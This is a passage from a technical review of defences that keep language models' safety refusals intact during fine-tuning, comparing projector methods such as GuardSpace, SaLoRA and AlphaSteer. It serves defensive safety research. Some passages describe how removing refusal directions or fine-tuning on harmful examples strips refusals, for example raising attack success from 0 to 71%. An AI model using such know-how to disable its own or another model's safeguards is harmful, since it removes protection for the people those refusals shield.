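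They also tried to preserve refusals by freezing the weights that scored highest for safety and fine-tuning the rest on Alpaca. Freezing 67% of the weights lowered the ASR from 53% to 23% when they trained on 10 examples, but only from 94% to 89% with 100 examples. This is weak evidence against projectors, because an exact projector would prevent changes to a layer's output on a recorded refusal state, while freezing some of the weights does not. The output is a sum over all the layer's weights, so the third that stayed trainable could still shift it.

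### SaLoRA

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) based a defence on a calculation like ActSVD, citing Wei and colleagues for the central step. For estimation, they record hidden states from both the prompts and the responses in a set made up of 70% of AdvBench's harmful prompts "along with their safe responses". That would be 364 prompts, although elsewhere they give the number as around 300.

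Li and colleagues don't say where the safe responses came from. The model under test may have produced them, or they may have come from another model or dataset. The source matters most for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which gave unsafe answers to 47.8% of the test prompts before any fine-tuning. If it failed as often on the 364 estimation prompts, it could have supplied its own refusals for only about 190 of them. Li and colleagues would then have needed another source for the rest, or a smaller estimation set.

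Li and colleagues study prompts together with responses because of an experiment with a linear classifier. They trained it on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe responses from benign prompts. After LoRA fine-tuning, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer, while after SaLoRA fine-tuning it stayed close to the original. They conclude that LoRA alters the features that refusals depend on. But the harmful examples contained refusals, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the wording of a refusal rather than the harm in the request.

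SaLoRA also constrains a different side of the layer. GuardSpace puts its projector on the input side of the adapter, which makes the update BAP. In SaLoRA, U holds the 32 leading output directions of WX, and the update is SBA with S = I − UUᵀ. Since the columns of U are orthogonal and have length one, UᵀS = Uᵀ − UᵀUUᵀ = 0, and therefore

Uᵀ(W + SBA)x = UᵀWx for every x.

SaLoRA preserves the 32 components of the layer's output along U for every input, harmful or harmless. Every other component can change, even on the sampled prompts. In a layer with 4,096 output coordinates, the preserved components are less than 1% of the total. An exact input-side projector instead preserves the whole output for inputs in the sampled span.

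Suppose, for example, that an unrestricted adapter would add (3, 2) to a layer's two output coordinates and that U is the first axis. SaLoRA reduces the addition to (0, 2) on every prompt. GuardSpace reduces it to (0, 0) on a sampled prompt but leaves the full (3, 2) on a prompt with a leakage of 1.

Adding refusals to the estimation set also affects the two designs differently. With an exact null space, extra states can only add protection, because a direction stays free only if it is orthogonal to the states of both requests and refusals. SaLoRA always keeps 32 directions, so directions prominent in refusals can displace directions prominent in requests. Longer refusals make this more likely because they contribute more columns to X.

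Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and tested them on the remaining 30% of AdvBench, using Llama Guard 3 as the moderation classifier. The table shows HS as a percentage, first for rank-16 adapters and then for rank-32 adapters.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
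| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

SaLoRA kept most refusals in the three Llama models when tested on prompts much like those in the estimation set. Mistral was safer after fine-tuning than before, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to safety features growing stronger as others weaken. An output-side projector allows this because most of the output can still change on every prompt.

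In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on commonsense reasoning. SaLoRA's average accuracy was 1.8 to 3.7 points higher than plain LoRA's, and its HS was at most 1.4%, compared with 5.8% to 8.5% for LoRA. The higher accuracy depended on starting values that they computed from the fine-tuning data. Without those values, SaLoRA was less accurate than plain LoRA.

None of these experiments removes the responses from the estimation set, so they can't show how much the responses contribute. The overall results are also in doubt. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues got mixed results with SaLoRA, as described earlier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the baselines that beat SaLoRA include plain LoRA, which has no defence. Zhang and colleagues give no figures and don't say whether SaLoRA fell short on safety, accuracy or both.

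The training data may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instruction and reasoning data, while a tenth of the examples in the standard GuardSpace set-up are harmful. Such examples push the model directly towards compliance, which it can still learn because SaLoRA leaves most output directions open. The papers concerned don't test this explanation.

### Which token of the prompt carries the refusal

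The position of the recorded token matters even when the estimation set contains no completions. Chat models wrap each request in a template of fixed markers, some of which follow the request and mark where the model's reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. The model can draw on the whole request at either position.

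To tell harmfulness and refusal apart, Zhao and colleagues examined the hidden states for harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last request token, but by whether the model refused at the last template token. This shift appeared in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, although in Llama 2 it emerged only in the later layers.

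The closing template tokens also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

They then tested whether the states at each position can cause refusals. At the last request token, they computed the difference between the average states on harmful and harmless requests, which they call the harmfulness direction. At the last template token, they subtracted the average state on accepted requests from the average on refused ones to get a refusal direction. They added each direction to the model's hidden states on harmless requests and counted the refusals.

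On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of the harmless requests, at layer 9, and the refusal direction reached 100% at layer 11. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues plot those rates without giving exact figures, but they report that the harmfulness direction had its strongest effect at layer 9 in Llama 2 and at about layer 13 in Qwen2. They suggest that a signal of harm is not always enough to make a model refuse.

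A further experiment on Qwen2 and Llama 3 supports the distinction. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and required the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction usually left the reply at "No", which is consistent with that direction mainly making negative replies more likely. The comparison is not perfectly even, because they added the refusal direction at every token but the harmfulness direction only at tokens before the question.

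These findings make the choice of token important for a method such as CWAC, which appears to record one state per prompt. A state from the last token of the request would cover the model's assessment of harm but could leave the step from assessment to refusal unprotected. GuardSpace records states at every token of its prompts, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether this includes the template. If it doesn't, X lacks the state from which the model computes the first word of its answer.

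It is less clear which position most needs protection. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers and found that it began to accept new harmful requests. Yet its states at the last request token still represented those requests as harmful almost as strongly as before. They report a similar result for the refusal signal. But both measures average over all layers, so they could miss a change confined to the last few, where Guo and colleagues locate the fault.

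The refusal signal also varies less between kinds of harm than the harmfulness signal does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the harmfulness directions for other categories (1 means the same direction). The average for the refusal direction was 0.89. States that reflect refusal may therefore add fewer new directions per topic than states that reflect the request, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure the spans that a projector would use.

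### What each choice protects

The middle column of the table follows from the algebra and assumes an exact projector on every weight matrix that fine-tuning changes. The last column gives the experimental evidence from the studies discussed so far.

| Recorded tokens | What the projector preserves | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request and template | Probabilities for the first token of the answer | Low HS with GuardSpace and CWAC, though neither fully documents which tokens it records |
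| The same, plus the model's own refusal | Probabilities for every token of that refusal | No comparison with requests alone |
| The same, plus a stock refusal | Probabilities for the first token, and for later tokens as long as the model follows the stock text | No comparison with the model's own refusals |
| Refusal only | Each layer's response to the recorded states, but not the states themselves | Wei and colleagues used such states to rank weights, not to build a projector for fine-tuning |

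A stock refusal is a standard sentence that the developer attaches to every request. Suppose the model would answer a request with "I cannot fulfill your request", but the developer records "Sorry, I can't help with that". These differ from the first word. Because X contains the request, the projector keeps "I" as the model's most likely first word. After that, the model computes states that X does not contain. Some of them may have low leakage because the two sentences are similar in meaning, but the algebra does not guarantee it. Recording the model's own refusal avoids this problem under greedy decoding because the model will write the same text.

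When a model samples its words at random, a recorded refusal is only one of many answers it could have given. Recording several answers to each request, as in the datasets of Wei and colleagues, would cover more of them.

A stock refusal can be attached to any request, including one that the model answers, but this does not teach the model to refuse that request. If the model gave the stock sentence a probability of 2% before fine-tuning, the projector keeps it at 2%, and it also keeps the first word of the unsafe answer more likely than the first word of the refusal. For these requests, the stock text can at most preserve the model's ability to finish a refusal that it has already begun. Using only the model's own refusals would leave these requests out. That would exclude few requests for the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, which refused at least 96% of AdvBench requests,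 but about half for the Mistral model that Li and colleagues used.

A longer refusal extends the guarantee further into the answer but leaves less freedom for fine-tuning. In the datasets of Wei and colleagues, a full refusal is about 127 tokens longer than its judgement segment, so using full refusals for 128 pairs adds some 16,000 vectors to X. This is roughly four times the number of input coordinates in most layers of Llama-2-7B, so an exact projector might leave fine-tuning no free direction. Much of the added text would also be ordinary prose, so the projector would restrict how the model writes in general.

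A short opening avoids most of this drawback, and it might be enough if researchers are right that alignment mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. Wei and colleagues' similar results from their two datasets fit this view, but they come from ranking weights, not from fine-tuning with a projector. The guarantee for a short opening ends one token after it, so fine-tuning could still teach the model to write "I am sorry" and then answer the request.

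## Harmless prompts as a contrast

A projector built from harmful prompts protects whatever makes those prompts harmful, along with everything they share with other text. The second-moment matrix shows how large the shared part can be. If the n recorded states have the average μ, then

C = XXᵀ = n·μμᵀ + Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

The first term comes from the average state and the second from differences between prompts. In the three-dimensional example, the harmful states (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) have the average (3, 1.5, 0). The diagonal of C sums to 23. The average contributes 22.5 of this, including 18 from the first coordinate, which harmless prompts share. The leading eigenvector, roughly (0.89, 0.46, 0), therefore points mostly along the shared axis.

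Wei and colleagues found a similar overlap in Llama-2-7B-chat, where the output direction most active during refusals was also needed for ordinary answers. When they removed only that direction, one of 4,096, the model's average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.38.

Harmless prompts can help separate the two. A developer can subtract the average state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, delete the directions that harmless prompts use, or protect the harmless prompts instead of the harmful ones.

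### Subtracting the harmless average

The simplest contrast is the difference in means:

r = (1/n_h) Σ x_harmful − (1/n_b) Σ x_harmless

Here n_h and n_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Any feature with the same average strength in both sets cancels out. In the example, r = (0, 1.5, 0), so only the second axis remains.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, turned this formula into a standard method. They drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca. For each class, they used 128 prompts to compute the averages and 32 for validation. They computed r at every layer for every template token after the request, which gave one candidate vector per layer and token pair.

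They used three checks on the validation prompts to choose among the candidates. Removing the vector from the hidden states had to stop the model refusing harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and the model's other behaviour had to change as little as possible. The chosen vector had both effects on new prompts in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The checks matter because a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without influencing refusals. Wei and colleagues could tell the two classes apart with over 95% accuracy from the output of more than half of the attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, but the most accurate heads were a poor guide to where refusals come from.

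In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that r matters. They computed r at the final token in six models, then added other vectors, associated with traits such as sycophancy or openness, to the models' hidden states. Under a simple jailbreak, the more a vector pointed along r, the more it lowered the ASR. This alignment explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on the ASR in five of the models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Each regression uses few points (the correlation and p-value for the 3B model imply about nine vectors), but they also ran a causal test, in which removing the part of each vector that lay along r shrank its effect on the ASR.

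That test only partly resembles using a projector to protect r from a weight update, because a fixed vector cannot adapt, while fine-tuning can erode refusals in another way.

The vector from Arditi and colleagues would need recomputing before an input-side projector could use it. It comes from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. GuardSpace and CWAC use the vectors that enter individual weight matrices, and some of those vectors have different coordinates from the residual stream.

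### What subtraction gives up

Suppose a developer recomputes r at the input of a layer and protects only that direction. With r̂ for r scaled to length one, the projector is P = I − r̂r̂ᵀ. Since Pr = 0,

(W + ΔWP)(μ_harmful − μ_harmless) = W(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

The projector therefore preserves the average gap between the layer's outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. It does not preserve the outputs themselves.

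In the example, P sets the second coordinate of an update to zero, so the row (5, −4, 2) becomes (5, 0, 2). The outputs on (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) both shift by 15, compared with 11 and 7 without any projector. The contrast-based projector increases the change to both harmful outputs because the part of the update it removes had offset some of the rest. The output on the harmless state (3, 0, 0) also shifts by 15, so the gap between harmful and harmless outputs stays as it was before the update.

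A preserved gap might be enough for a model to keep refusing if later layers respond to the difference between harmful and ordinary requests, but this isn't guaranteed. The argument that exact protection extends from one layer to the next relied on every output staying the same. Here the first projected layer already changes its outputs on the sampled prompts, so the next layer receives new inputs and the r recorded there is out of date.

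In return, the contrast projector restricts fine-tuning much less. The harmless state has a leakage of 0 under the projector built from harmful states and 1 under the contrast projector, so a customer can teach the layer to treat ordinary text differently only with the contrast projector.

### Adding the variation within each class

A single direction may be too little to protect. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, built a larger subspace around the difference in means for guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. For each layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of every prompt and stacked three blocks of rows into a matrix A:

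- the harmful states minus the harmful average
- the harmless states minus the harmless average
- up to 32 copies of the difference in means, each multiplied by 5

They then kept the 32 leading right singular vectors of A. These are the leading eigenvectors of

AᵀA = S_harmful + S_harmless + 800·rrᵀ

where each S collects the variation within one class, and 800 is 32 × 5². Had Hossain and colleagues pooled their 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and subtracted a single overall average, the factor on rrᵀ would have been 20. The copies thus give the contrast 40 times its natural weight, which is meant to put it first among the singular vectors.

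Only r comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, although Hossain and colleagues describe all 32 directions as the ones that best discriminate between the two classes. The other two blocks capture how harmful prompts differ from one another and how harmless prompts differ from one another, which includes topic and wording. Some prompts are also repeated. The 80 prompts include only 38 different harmful ones and 20 different harmless ones, so A can yield at most 57 directions.

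Hossain and colleagues use the subspace in a penalty instead of a projector. During fine-tuning, they run the safety prompts through both the original and the current model and penalise any difference along the 32 directions. One advantage over projecting a single layer's update is that the penalty also captures drift from earlier layers. However, it gives no exact guarantee, because a strong enough training signal can outweigh it. The penalty's weights also undo some of the contrast with harmless prompts, because they depend on how large the hidden states are along each direction, with no average subtracted. Directions that overlap with features common to all text therefore count for more.

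Fine-tuning one guard model, Granite Guardian, on 2,000 Alpaca examples cut its refusals from 17 of 20 test prompts (85%) to 0. The penalty brought them back to 15 (75%), a recovery too large to be chance.

It is harder to tell whether the contrast was responsible. Fine-tuning clearly moved LlamaGuard-3's hidden states along the subspace's directions. Their average movement within the subspace was 51% as long as their total movement, compared with about 9% expected for a random set of 32 directions out of 4,096. But the subspace contains the main ways prompts of either class vary, and ordinary training could well move hidden states along those directions for reasons unrelated to safety.

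### Deleting the directions of ordinary text

Subtraction cancels one average vector, whereas Wei and colleagues removed a whole subspace of directions used in ordinary answers. They applied ActSVD, which finds a layer's leading output directions, to their recorded refusals and then to ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca. They had filtered safety-related examples out of Alpaca by searching for sensitive phrases. This filter is necessary because any refusals left among the ordinary answers would cause the method to delete the directions it is meant to find.

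Let Πˢ be the projection onto the leading output directions for refusals and Πᵘ the projection onto those for ordinary answers (u stands for utility). The part of the weights specific to safety is then

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

In the product ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW, read from right to left, W computes the layer's output, Πˢ keeps the part that is prominent in refusals, and I − Πᵘ removes whatever ordinary answers also use. ΔW is a piece of the original weights, and Wei and colleagues subtracted it from W to see what depended on it.

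In one setting, they took six leading refusal directions and subtracted their overlap with 96 directions for ordinary answers. Removing what was left of the six directions from the model raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0 to 71% and left accuracy on the general tasks at 0.58. Without the subtraction, removing just one direction had cut accuracy to 0.38. Refusals in Llama-2-7B-chat therefore depend on a small set of output directions that are largely unnecessary for the six general tasks.

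This does not show that protecting those directions would preserve refusals, because fine-tuning could leave them unchanged and weaken refusals through the directions shared with ordinary text. Wei and colleagues did not test such protection, and they remark that freezing directions is harder than freezing individual weights. SaLoRA does hold output directions fixed, but without first excluding the shared ones.

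The result of deletion also depends on how many harmless directions the developer deletes. Suppose the harmless set in the example contains (3, 0, 0) and (3, 0.5, 0), where the second state comes from a harmless request with some dangerous-sounding words. The difference in means is (0, 1.25, 0), which still points along the second axis. But the two harmless states span the first and second axes, so deleting their whole span leaves nothing of the harmful states. Deleting only their leading direction, roughly (1.00, 0.08, 0), leaves the direction (−0.08, 1.00, 0), which is close to that of the difference in means.

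### Protecting the harmless prompts instead

Other methods instead fill X with states from harmless prompts, so the projector protects ordinary behaviour while the developer changes how the model responds to harmful requests. These methods aim to make a model safer without making it less useful, rather than to preserve refusals during a customer's fine-tuning.

| Method | What the projector acts on | Harmless data it protects |
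|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | A matrix that computes an addition to the hidden states while the model runs | Last-token states of 10,000 Alpaca prompts and 4,000 CoCoNot prompts |
| NSPO | Gradients during safety training | States from "general reasoning data" |
| DNAlign | Signals added to the model's internal state while it runs | Final-layer states of 20,000 neutral prompts from SHP, a dataset of human preferences |

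NSPO is the closest mirror image of GuardSpace. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a model to give safer answers, and multiply each gradient G by a projector P built from general data. They keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is at most 0.0005. They prove that a small enough step along the projected gradient GP does not set back the safety objective, because the inner product of G and GP is ‖GP‖², which is never negative. However, if GP is close to zero, the step barely improves that objective.

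Leakage determines how much of the gradient survives. For one token with hidden state x, the gradient of a linear layer's weights has the form δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient at the layer's output. Projection turns it into δ(Px)ᵀ, so

‖δ(Px)ᵀ‖² / ‖δxᵀ‖² = ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖² = leakage(x)

The leakage of a customer's training examples limits how quickly the model can learn from them under GuardSpace, while under NSPO the leakage of harmful prompts limits how quickly it can learn to refuse. Niu and colleagues report that NSPO improves safety more than earlier methods on seven benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. These results would be impossible if harmful prompts lay entirely inside the span of the general data.

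*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion without changing any weights. It adds a vector ΔPh to each hidden state h in selected layers. The matrix P is computed from the harmless prompts so that the addition is close to zero for them. The method fits Δ by regression on 2,000 malicious prompts so that the addition approximates a refusal vector. The table shows the average percentage of jailbreak attempts that the model refused and its average score, also in per cent, on four tests of usefulness.

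| Model | Refused: original | Refused: AlphaSteer | Usefulness: original | Usefulness: AlphaSteer | Usefulness: vector added to every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 67.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.6 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 75.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 24.7 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 2.4 |

These results bear on a control experiment that GuardSpace lacks, which would use a projector made from harmless prompts. Even with 14,000 harmless prompts in X, enough of a malicious prompt's hidden state lies outside the protected part to switch refusal on. Fine-tuning could presumably use the same unprotected part to switch refusal off. This inference is limited because Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest eigenvalues (apparently 60% of the total) as zero, which leaves far more directions unprotected than an exact null space would. They also chose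 Δ to produce refusals, while a customer's training has no such target. Still, the results give reason to doubt that harmless prompts alone would protect refusals as well as harmful ones.

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks similar to the other two methods but lacks their guarantee that states in the protected span stay unchanged. It computes a control signal u at each step of the answer and adds Pu to the model's hidden state. Dang, Zhao and colleagues argue that this leaves neutral prompts essentially unaffected, because Pu is orthogonal to the main directions of neutral states. However, DNAlign applies P to the signal rather than to the hidden state, as the other methods do, so the state changes whenever Pu is not zero. At the last layer, the scores for the next token shift by W(Pu), whatever the prompt. The reported results are consistent with this. On prompts from SHP,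 the source of the protected states, Vicuna-7B's average score from a reward model rose from 0.39 to 1.08, which means its answers changed, although they may have improved.

In the example, the projectors change the same update in different ways. Each entry in the last three columns is the shift in the layer's output caused by the row (5, −4, 2) after projection.

| States used for the projector | Projected row | Harmful (3, 1, 0) | Harmful (3, 2, 0) | Harmless (3, 0, 0) |
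|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projector | (5, −4, 2) | 11 | 7 | 15 |
| Harmful | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful minus harmless | (5, 0, 2) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Harmless | (0, −4, 2) | −4 | −8 | 0 |

Only the projector built from harmful states keeps both harmful outputs fixed. But it also keeps the harmless output fixed, which the contrast with harmless prompts is meant to avoid.

### Which harmless prompts to use

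Subtraction isolates whatever differs between the two sets, which may include more than harm. Alpaca instructions differ from AdvBench requests in topic and tone as well as intent. The problem is worse in the guard-model study, which compares factual questions with requests about topics such as ransomware and counterfeiting. Its difference in means may partly reflect whether a prompt asks for a fact or for instructions.

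Harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones would cancel more of the topic's contribution. If the third coordinate of the example stands for a topic such as chemistry, a harmful chemistry request has the state (3, 1, 1), a harmless chemistry question (3, 0, 1) and a general instruction (3, 0, 0). Subtracting the general instruction from the harmful request gives (0, 1, 1), which mixes harm with chemistry, while subtracting the harmless chemistry question gives (0, 1, 0), which contains only harm.

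The two contrasts preserve different distinctions during fine-tuning. Protecting the general contrast, (0, 1, 1), turns the update (5, −4, 2) into (5, −3, 3). The outputs on the harmful request and the general instruction both shift by 15, but the output on the harmless chemistry question shifts by 18, so the layer's distinction between harmful and harmless chemistry changes. Protecting the matched contrast, (0, 1, 0), turns the update into (5, 0, 2). Both chemistry outputs then shift by 17, which preserves the distinction between them, while the output on the general instruction shifts by 15. A developer would want the matched contrast if the worry is that the model will start to confuse dangerous chemistry with homework, and the general contrast if the worry is that it will lose the signal that a request concerns a risky subject at all. JailbreakBench includes matched harmless requests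 that could be used to compare the two contrasts.

Subtracting activations for harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, cancels the effect of alarming words, so the difference should be closer to the model's representation of harmful intent. However, some models refuse these harmless prompts too. Gemma-2-9b-IT complied with only 82% of the 250 harmless but unsafe-looking prompts in XSTest. If a model refuses both kinds of prompt, their activations may be similar, and subtraction could remove part of the refusal signal along with the effect of the misleading words. Keeping only the harmless prompts that the model answers would reduce this problem.

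Harmless prompts that look harmful are also useful for methods that protect harmless prompts, because they lie close to the boundary that the developer wants to move. Under AlphaSteer, compliance on XSTest fell by 1.2 points for Llama, 1.6 for Qwen and 2.8 for Gemma, or between three and seven prompts. By contrast, adding the refusal vector to every prompt cut Llama's compliance from 92.4% to 4.0%. The CoCoNot prompts may have helped AlphaSteer, since that dataset concerns requests that models should decline. But Sheng and colleagues call the 4,000 prompts benign without saying how they selected them, and they do not report a run with Alpaca alone. It is similarly unclear which part of OR-Bench GuardSpace used.

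The contrast can also be drawn using only harmful prompts. Sheng and colleagues ran 720 malicious prompts through the model and computed their refusal vector by subtracting the average state on those it answered from the average on those it refused. Because both groups are harmful, the subtraction largely removes harmfulness and leaves the decision to refuse. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. However, a well-aligned model answers few malicious prompts, which leaves a small sample for one of the two averages.

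### Whether safety has directions of its own

These contrasts all assume that something specific to safety remains after the shared part is removed. Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They looked for separate safety directions in the weights and hidden states of five open-source models from the Llama and Qwen families. Subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and prompts with different implications for safety activated overlapping representations. They conclude that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limits.

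Wei and colleagues also found overlap, which they measured between the 100 leading output directions for refusals, Uˢ, and the 100 leading ones for ordinary answers, Uᵘ:

φ = ‖(Uᵘ)ᵀUˢ‖² / 100

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The measure is 0 when the two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when they coincide. It would be about 100/4,096, or 0.024, for two random subspaces of this size in 4,096 dimensions. The overlap was larger in attention layers than in feed-forward layers, so a contrast may work better in feed-forward layers. CWAC projects a feed-forward matrix, though for other reasons.

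Exact protection of sampled harmful prompts does not require safety to have directions of its own. The equation PX = 0 holds however much the harmful and harmless states overlap, so the layer's outputs on the sampled harmful prompts stay fixed. If harmful and harmless prompts used exactly the same directions, the projector would still preserve every sampled refusal, but a customer fine-tuning the model could no longer teach the layer anything about ordinary text.

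Overlap therefore hinders learning, by an amount that has to be measured. GuardSpace's projector reduced task accuracy only slightly in most settings, so the harmful prompts left considerable room for learning new tasks there. Accuracy could fall more on a task whose prompts lie closer to the harmful ones, such as answering questions about medicines.

The objection is much stronger against contrast methods. They leave the shared directions unprotected on the assumption that refusals can survive changes there. The remainder that Wei and colleagues isolated suggests that Llama-2-7B-chat has some directions specific to safety, even though its leading ones are shared. One could test whether protecting only those directions is enough by fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data, protecting the full span of the harmful prompts in one run and only the contrast directions in the other. None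 of the studies discussed here makes that comparison.

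## How many prompts, and how varied

An estimation set is a sample of the harmful requests a model might receive, and a developer has to choose its size and contents. Size and variety affect the safety subspace differently, but they are easy to confuse because a larger random sample usually contains more kinds of request. The GuardSpace experiment on sample size changed both at once.

### The GuardSpace count experiment

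Zhang and colleagues built projectors from five different numbers of harmful prompts and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with each one.

| Prompts | HS (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24.8 | 28.2 |
| 220 | 4.4 | 26.8 |
| 320 | 5.2 | 27.0 |
| 420 | 4.0 | 27.0 |
| 520 | 3.6 | 28.0 |

They conclude that 200 to 300 prompts are enough. With no projector, the HS was 52.0%. Using 120 prompts lowered it a little over half as much as using 520 did, which left the model less safe than AsFT did, at 14.4%.

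If the test set has 250 prompts, as the reported scores suggest, the model gave 62 unsafe answers with the smallest estimation set and 11 with the next one. That gap is far too large to come from the choice of test prompts. With each of the four larger sets, the model gave 9 to 13 unsafe answers, and these counts are too close to rank the sets.

It is less certain how many prompts are needed for the improvement. Zhang and colleagues report one result per size, so the run with 120 prompts may have had an unlucky sample or training run. Several independent samples at each size would settle this. The curve also covers only one model and one task. Mistral-7B-Instruct still had an HS of 12.4% with 520 prompts, so its curve might level off later or at a higher value.

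Accuracy hardly changed as the estimation set grew, though one might have expected it to fall because fine-tuning had fewer directions available. If the test has 500 problems, the difference between 28.2% and 26.8% is seven problems, well within sampling error.

### Counting the directions

The rank of X is the number of independent directions its columns span. It cannot exceed the number of columns or the number of coordinates, which is 4,096 for most layers of Llama-2-7B. The table below gives the number of columns, calculated rather than measured, for each size of estimation set. The table's last column assumes 18 tokens per prompt because Zhang and colleagues don't report the length of their prompts.

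| Prompts | Columns with one token per prompt | Columns with all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 2,160 |
| 220 | 220 | 3,960 |
| 320 | 320 | 5,760 |
| 420 | 420 | 7,560 |
| 520 | 520 | 9,360 |

With one token per prompt, 520 prompts protect at most 520 of the 4,096 directions, or 13%. Fine-tuning keeps the rest.

GuardSpace records every token, so each prompt adds many vectors. If all the vectors were independent, 220 prompts would leave only 136 free directions, and 320 would leave none. This is weak evidence that a lack of free directions caused the sharp fall in HS between 120 and 220 prompts, because the match depends on the assumed prompt length. At 12 tokens per prompt, it would take 342 prompts to fill the space, and at 30 tokens it would take 137. Accuracy would also have collapsed once the space was full, but it did not.

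The real rank must be lower in at least some layers, partly because prompts repeat each other. Prompts that start with the same words have identical hidden states until their wording differs, so the rank of X is at most the number of distinct prefixes of all lengths in the set. The limit is lower in Llama 2's first attention layer, where a word such as "how" adds only one direction even if it occurs in hundreds of prompts.

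In the wider feed-forward output matrix, with its 11,008 input coordinates, even 9,360 independent vectors would leave 1,648 directions free.

Everywhere else, the eigenvalue cut-off decides what stays free, and its effect depends on the number of prompts. C is a sum over the recorded states, and adding a state can raise C's eigenvalues but never lower them. Doubling the number of similar prompts roughly doubles the eigenvalues, so a fixed threshold τ becomes stricter as the set grows. Going from 120 to 520 similar prompts has about the same effect as keeping the 120 and dividing τ by 4.3.

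Part of the improvement in the GuardSpace curve could come from this stricter cut-off rather than the content of the extra prompts. Dividing C by the number of recorded states before applying τ would remove the effect. A developer could also free a fixed share of the eigenvectors, as AlphaSteer apparently does. The number of free directions would then stay the same at every sample size, which would be consistent with the flat accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't give their rule, so we can't tell from the curve which explanation is right.

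### How quickly the estimate settles

Once a cut-off is involved, choosing the sample size becomes a problem of statistical estimation. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over all the hidden states that the developer could have sampled, and let Σ̂ = C/n be the average over the n states actually recorded. The difficulty of estimating Σ depends on its effective rank:

r = tr(Σ) / ‖Σ‖

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the eigenvalues and ‖Σ‖ is the largest one. In the three-dimensional example, the eigenvalues of about 22.6, 0.4 and 0 give an effective rank of only 1.02, because nearly all the length lies along one direction. For independent states without extreme outliers, a standard result limits the expected error:

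E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≤ K · ‖Σ‖ · (√(r/n) + r/n)

The constant K does not depend on the number of coordinates, so a layer with 4,096 coordinates is no harder to sample than a smaller one with the same effective rank. When n is much larger than r, the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 120 to 520 independent states roughly halves it.

A small error in Σ̂ does not guarantee an accurate subspace. Suppose the developer protects the k leading eigenvectors, and let θ be the largest angle between the estimated subspace and the true one. The Davis–Kahan theorem gives

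sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

The denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. If Σ is scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 1 and the error is 0.05, then a gap of 0.5 means the angle is at most about 12 degrees. With a gap of 0.001, the bound is useless because the right-hand side is 100 and a sine never exceeds 1.

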